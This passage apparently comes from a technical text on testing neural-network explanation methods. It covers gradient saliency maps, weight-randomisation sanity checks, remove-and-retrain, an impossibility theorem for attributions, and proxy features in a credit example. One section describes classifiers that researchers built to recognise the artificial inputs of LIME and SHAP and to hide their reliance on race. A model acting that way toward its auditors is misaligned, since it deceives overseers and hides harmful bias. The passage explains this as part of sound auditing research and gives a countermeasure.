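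Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that score gradients usually look sensible because a class score also contains an implicit model of what images of that class look like, and the gradient reflects this model. They trained several versions of an 18-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. An extra training term brought the implicit model closer to the real images in one version and pushed it further away in another. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how well each network's accuracy held up. The first version did much better than the second, although its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 72.2 against 74.9 percent.

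In another test, they used each version's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the ordinary network. The first version's gradients identified the dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. So a map can do well on such a test because it describes the images, even if it comes from a different network.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients at all. That seems too strict, because using the probability instead has the opposite problem of saturation. The difference between two class scores, described earlier, avoids both problems.

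### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so if replacing them with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and to smaller networks trained on digits and clothing. They randomised Inception's weights in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the map after each stage with the original.

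Gradient maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, did not change even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs of the contributions, but with the signs removed the maps remained similar to the originals, and a bird was still recognisable after many stages of randomisation. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the bird comes partly from the photograph itself.

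In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with more than 95 percent accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, so a reader could have mistaken its maps for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Each image in its tasks contained two objects, only one of which determined the class. Guided backpropagation also passed on these tasks, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and looked different for random ones. An isolated object on a plain background is a poor test because almost any method will highlight it.

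Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of an image classifier built to produce its own maps, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the regions the model uses. Passing the check does not show this. It is only a minimum requirement, although failing is strong evidence against a method. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because its output would change with the weights.

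### Removing the top-ranked features

If a ranking is right, removing the top features should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. The simplest test of this replaces the top features and runs the same network again. However, accuracy may also fall because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows that removing pixels can make a network fail even when the photographs still contain most of the information needed to classify them. The network it tested classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

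Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests a ranking of pixels by removing the top-ranked ones from all training and test images, training a new network, and measuring its accuracy. It was tried on synthetic data with 4 informative features out of 16, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy did not fall until all 12 had been removed, showing correctly that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the same ranking seemed to work.

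Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ranking methods on three photograph collections, training five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did no better than random choice. Two of its variants did far better, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

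Shah and colleagues modified the test by training one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. For two standard image networks, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever less than 40 percent of the pixels remained. The pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for networks trained to resist misleading changes.

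These results are weaker evidence against gradients than they look, because retraining produces a new network that may rely on different features. If the lender with income in both euros and dollars removed the euro figure and retrained, the new network would use the dollars, although the original relied entirely on the euros. This kind of substitution is especially likely with images, because neighbouring pixels are often near-copies of each other. *GANMEX* (2020) also distinguishes removal without retraining, which tests the particular network, from removal with retraining, which is more a test of which features matter in the data set.

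The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs at random. Neither uses any information about a network. The accuracy after retraining was:

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

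A random rectangle appears to be an excellent explanation by this test because removing it takes out whole parts of the bird. If the removed pixels are scattered, a network can fill the gaps from their neighbours.

Blurring a map produces more compact areas. In the 2026 version of the work, Song and colleagues report that one kind of blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads out the highest values improved it in 74. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps improved their result. The same effect may partly explain the advantage of the squared-gradient methods, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects.

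The same method's map for a different image would be a fairer control than random pixels, because it would have a similar texture but no connection with the image being altered. If the image's own map still outperformed this control, the advantage would be more likely to come from locating the right features.

### A classifier that recognises artificial inputs

The checks so far assume that the classifier was not designed to mislead. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that were. These used a sensitive characteristic such as race to decide real cases, but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP, which rely heavily on artificial inputs, often reported the harmless feature as the important one.

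Repeating such an analysis with more samples does not help, because the extra inputs are artificial too. An auditor can instead find pairs of real people who are similar apart from the sensitive characteristic and compare the classifier's outputs for them. Close matches may be rare, and differences in other features can make the comparison less reliable, but the classifier cannot treat these inputs as artificial. If the real pairs show a difference that the artificial inputs do not, the auditor has grounds to demand access to the model.

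### The impossibility theorem

Even an honest network and an exact calculation may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a limited distance from its present value. For example, would a little more income raise or lower the approval probability? They ask whether a feature's contribution can settle this if the method that produced it has two properties:

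- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, and that the possible networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this.

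The conclusion is that no rule for reading the contribution can do better than guessing in the worst case. If the rule detects one kind of behaviour with a certain guaranteed probability, it may raise a false alarm at least as often. Three networks with a single feature show why. The applicant's income is 0.5, and the baseline is an income of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Contribution of income |
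|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

With one feature, completeness means the contribution must equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. A and B get the same contribution, but a small rise in income helps the applicant in A and hurts them in B. A and C respond identically to small changes in the applicant's income but get opposite contributions. This is because the contribution depends on the output at the baseline, which is far from any income the applicant could realistically reach.

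The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. A gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, and it immediately distinguishes A from B. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so the methods it covers might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether different methods could be used to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

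A simple solution, also proposed by Bilodeau and colleagues, is to state the question precisely and run the network on the inputs it concerns. For the income-and-savings classifier, the question could be whether any rise in income of up to 0.1 would change the approval probability by at least 0.01. The probability never changes faster than 1 per unit of income. If a change of 0.01 occurs somewhere in the range, the output must differ from its present value along a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a tenth of the range. An income chosen at random from the range has at least a 10 percent chance of landing in that stretch, and the probability that 30 such incomes all miss it is at most 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the output is constant throughout the range, the test never falsely reports a change.

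This takes little computation for one feature, but the number of runs grows exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1 percent change in the output more than 90 percent of the time takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels. The calculation also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, which is easy to find for the credit classifier but hard for a large network. Most practical questions, such as what a 10 percent rise in income would do, involve only one change and need only two runs.

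### Why this pattern got its class

The credit classifier supports Corbett-Clark's objection that sensitivity analysis does not explain single decisions. An applicant with no income and no savings has an approval probability of 0.047 and is refused, while one at the top of both scales has a probability of 0.953 and is approved. Both have the same sensitivities, 0.181 for income and 0.090 for savings, so the sensitivities cannot explain why the decisions differ.

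The rule "Approve anyone with an income above 0.75, whatever their savings" is true of this network and accounts for the second applicant's approval. But Corbett-Clark points out that methods that guarantee agreement with the network need many rules to cover most of the data, while methods that produce a short list give up that guarantee. He considered about a dozen rules the most a person can follow. For a classifier of photographs, rules about individual pixels would be useless.

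His objection is right about derivatives alone, but it has less force against larger changes. The analyst can report that raising the first applicant's income to just above 0.75 would bring approval, while no amount of savings alone would. Low income is therefore something that would have to change, and the analyst can confirm this with two or three runs of the network. This finding is still narrower than a rule, because it describes one applicant and doesn't show who else the lender would refuse.

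### The model's response and the effect in the world

All the checks above concern the network. Hahn distinguishes between the relationship in nature, the data collected about it, and the model trained on those data. A sensitivity can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about nature, most often when a feature is a proxy for something the data do not contain.

Suppose that 95 percent of borrowers with a steady job repay their loans, against 75 percent of the others, and that nothing else matters. The lender has no information about jobs, but it knows how long each borrower has lived at the same address. Of the long-term residents, 80 percent have a steady job; of the recent movers, 40 percent do. The repayment rates are then:

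```
long-term residents:  0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91
recent movers:        0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83
```

A well-trained network will learn these two figures, so changing an applicant from a recent mover to a long-term resident raises the predicted probability of repayment by 0.08, and retrained networks will give the same result. In this example, however, staying at the same address has no effect on whether someone repays. An applicant can therefore expect a better score after staying longer, but a lender would be wrong to expect fewer defaults from a policy that encourages borrowers not to move.

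If the lender added job records and retrained, the sensitivity to address should fall to about zero. This check helps only when someone has thought of the missing feature and can get data on it. Otherwise, finding the effect of address would require an experiment that changed addresses, or causal assumptions from outside the data.

Sensitivity analysis can also miss an influence that acts through a proxy. A network that never receives an applicant's race has zero sensitivity to race by construction, but it may still treat racial groups differently because it uses postcodes, which can correlate with race. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the network's decisions across racial groups, using separate records of race.
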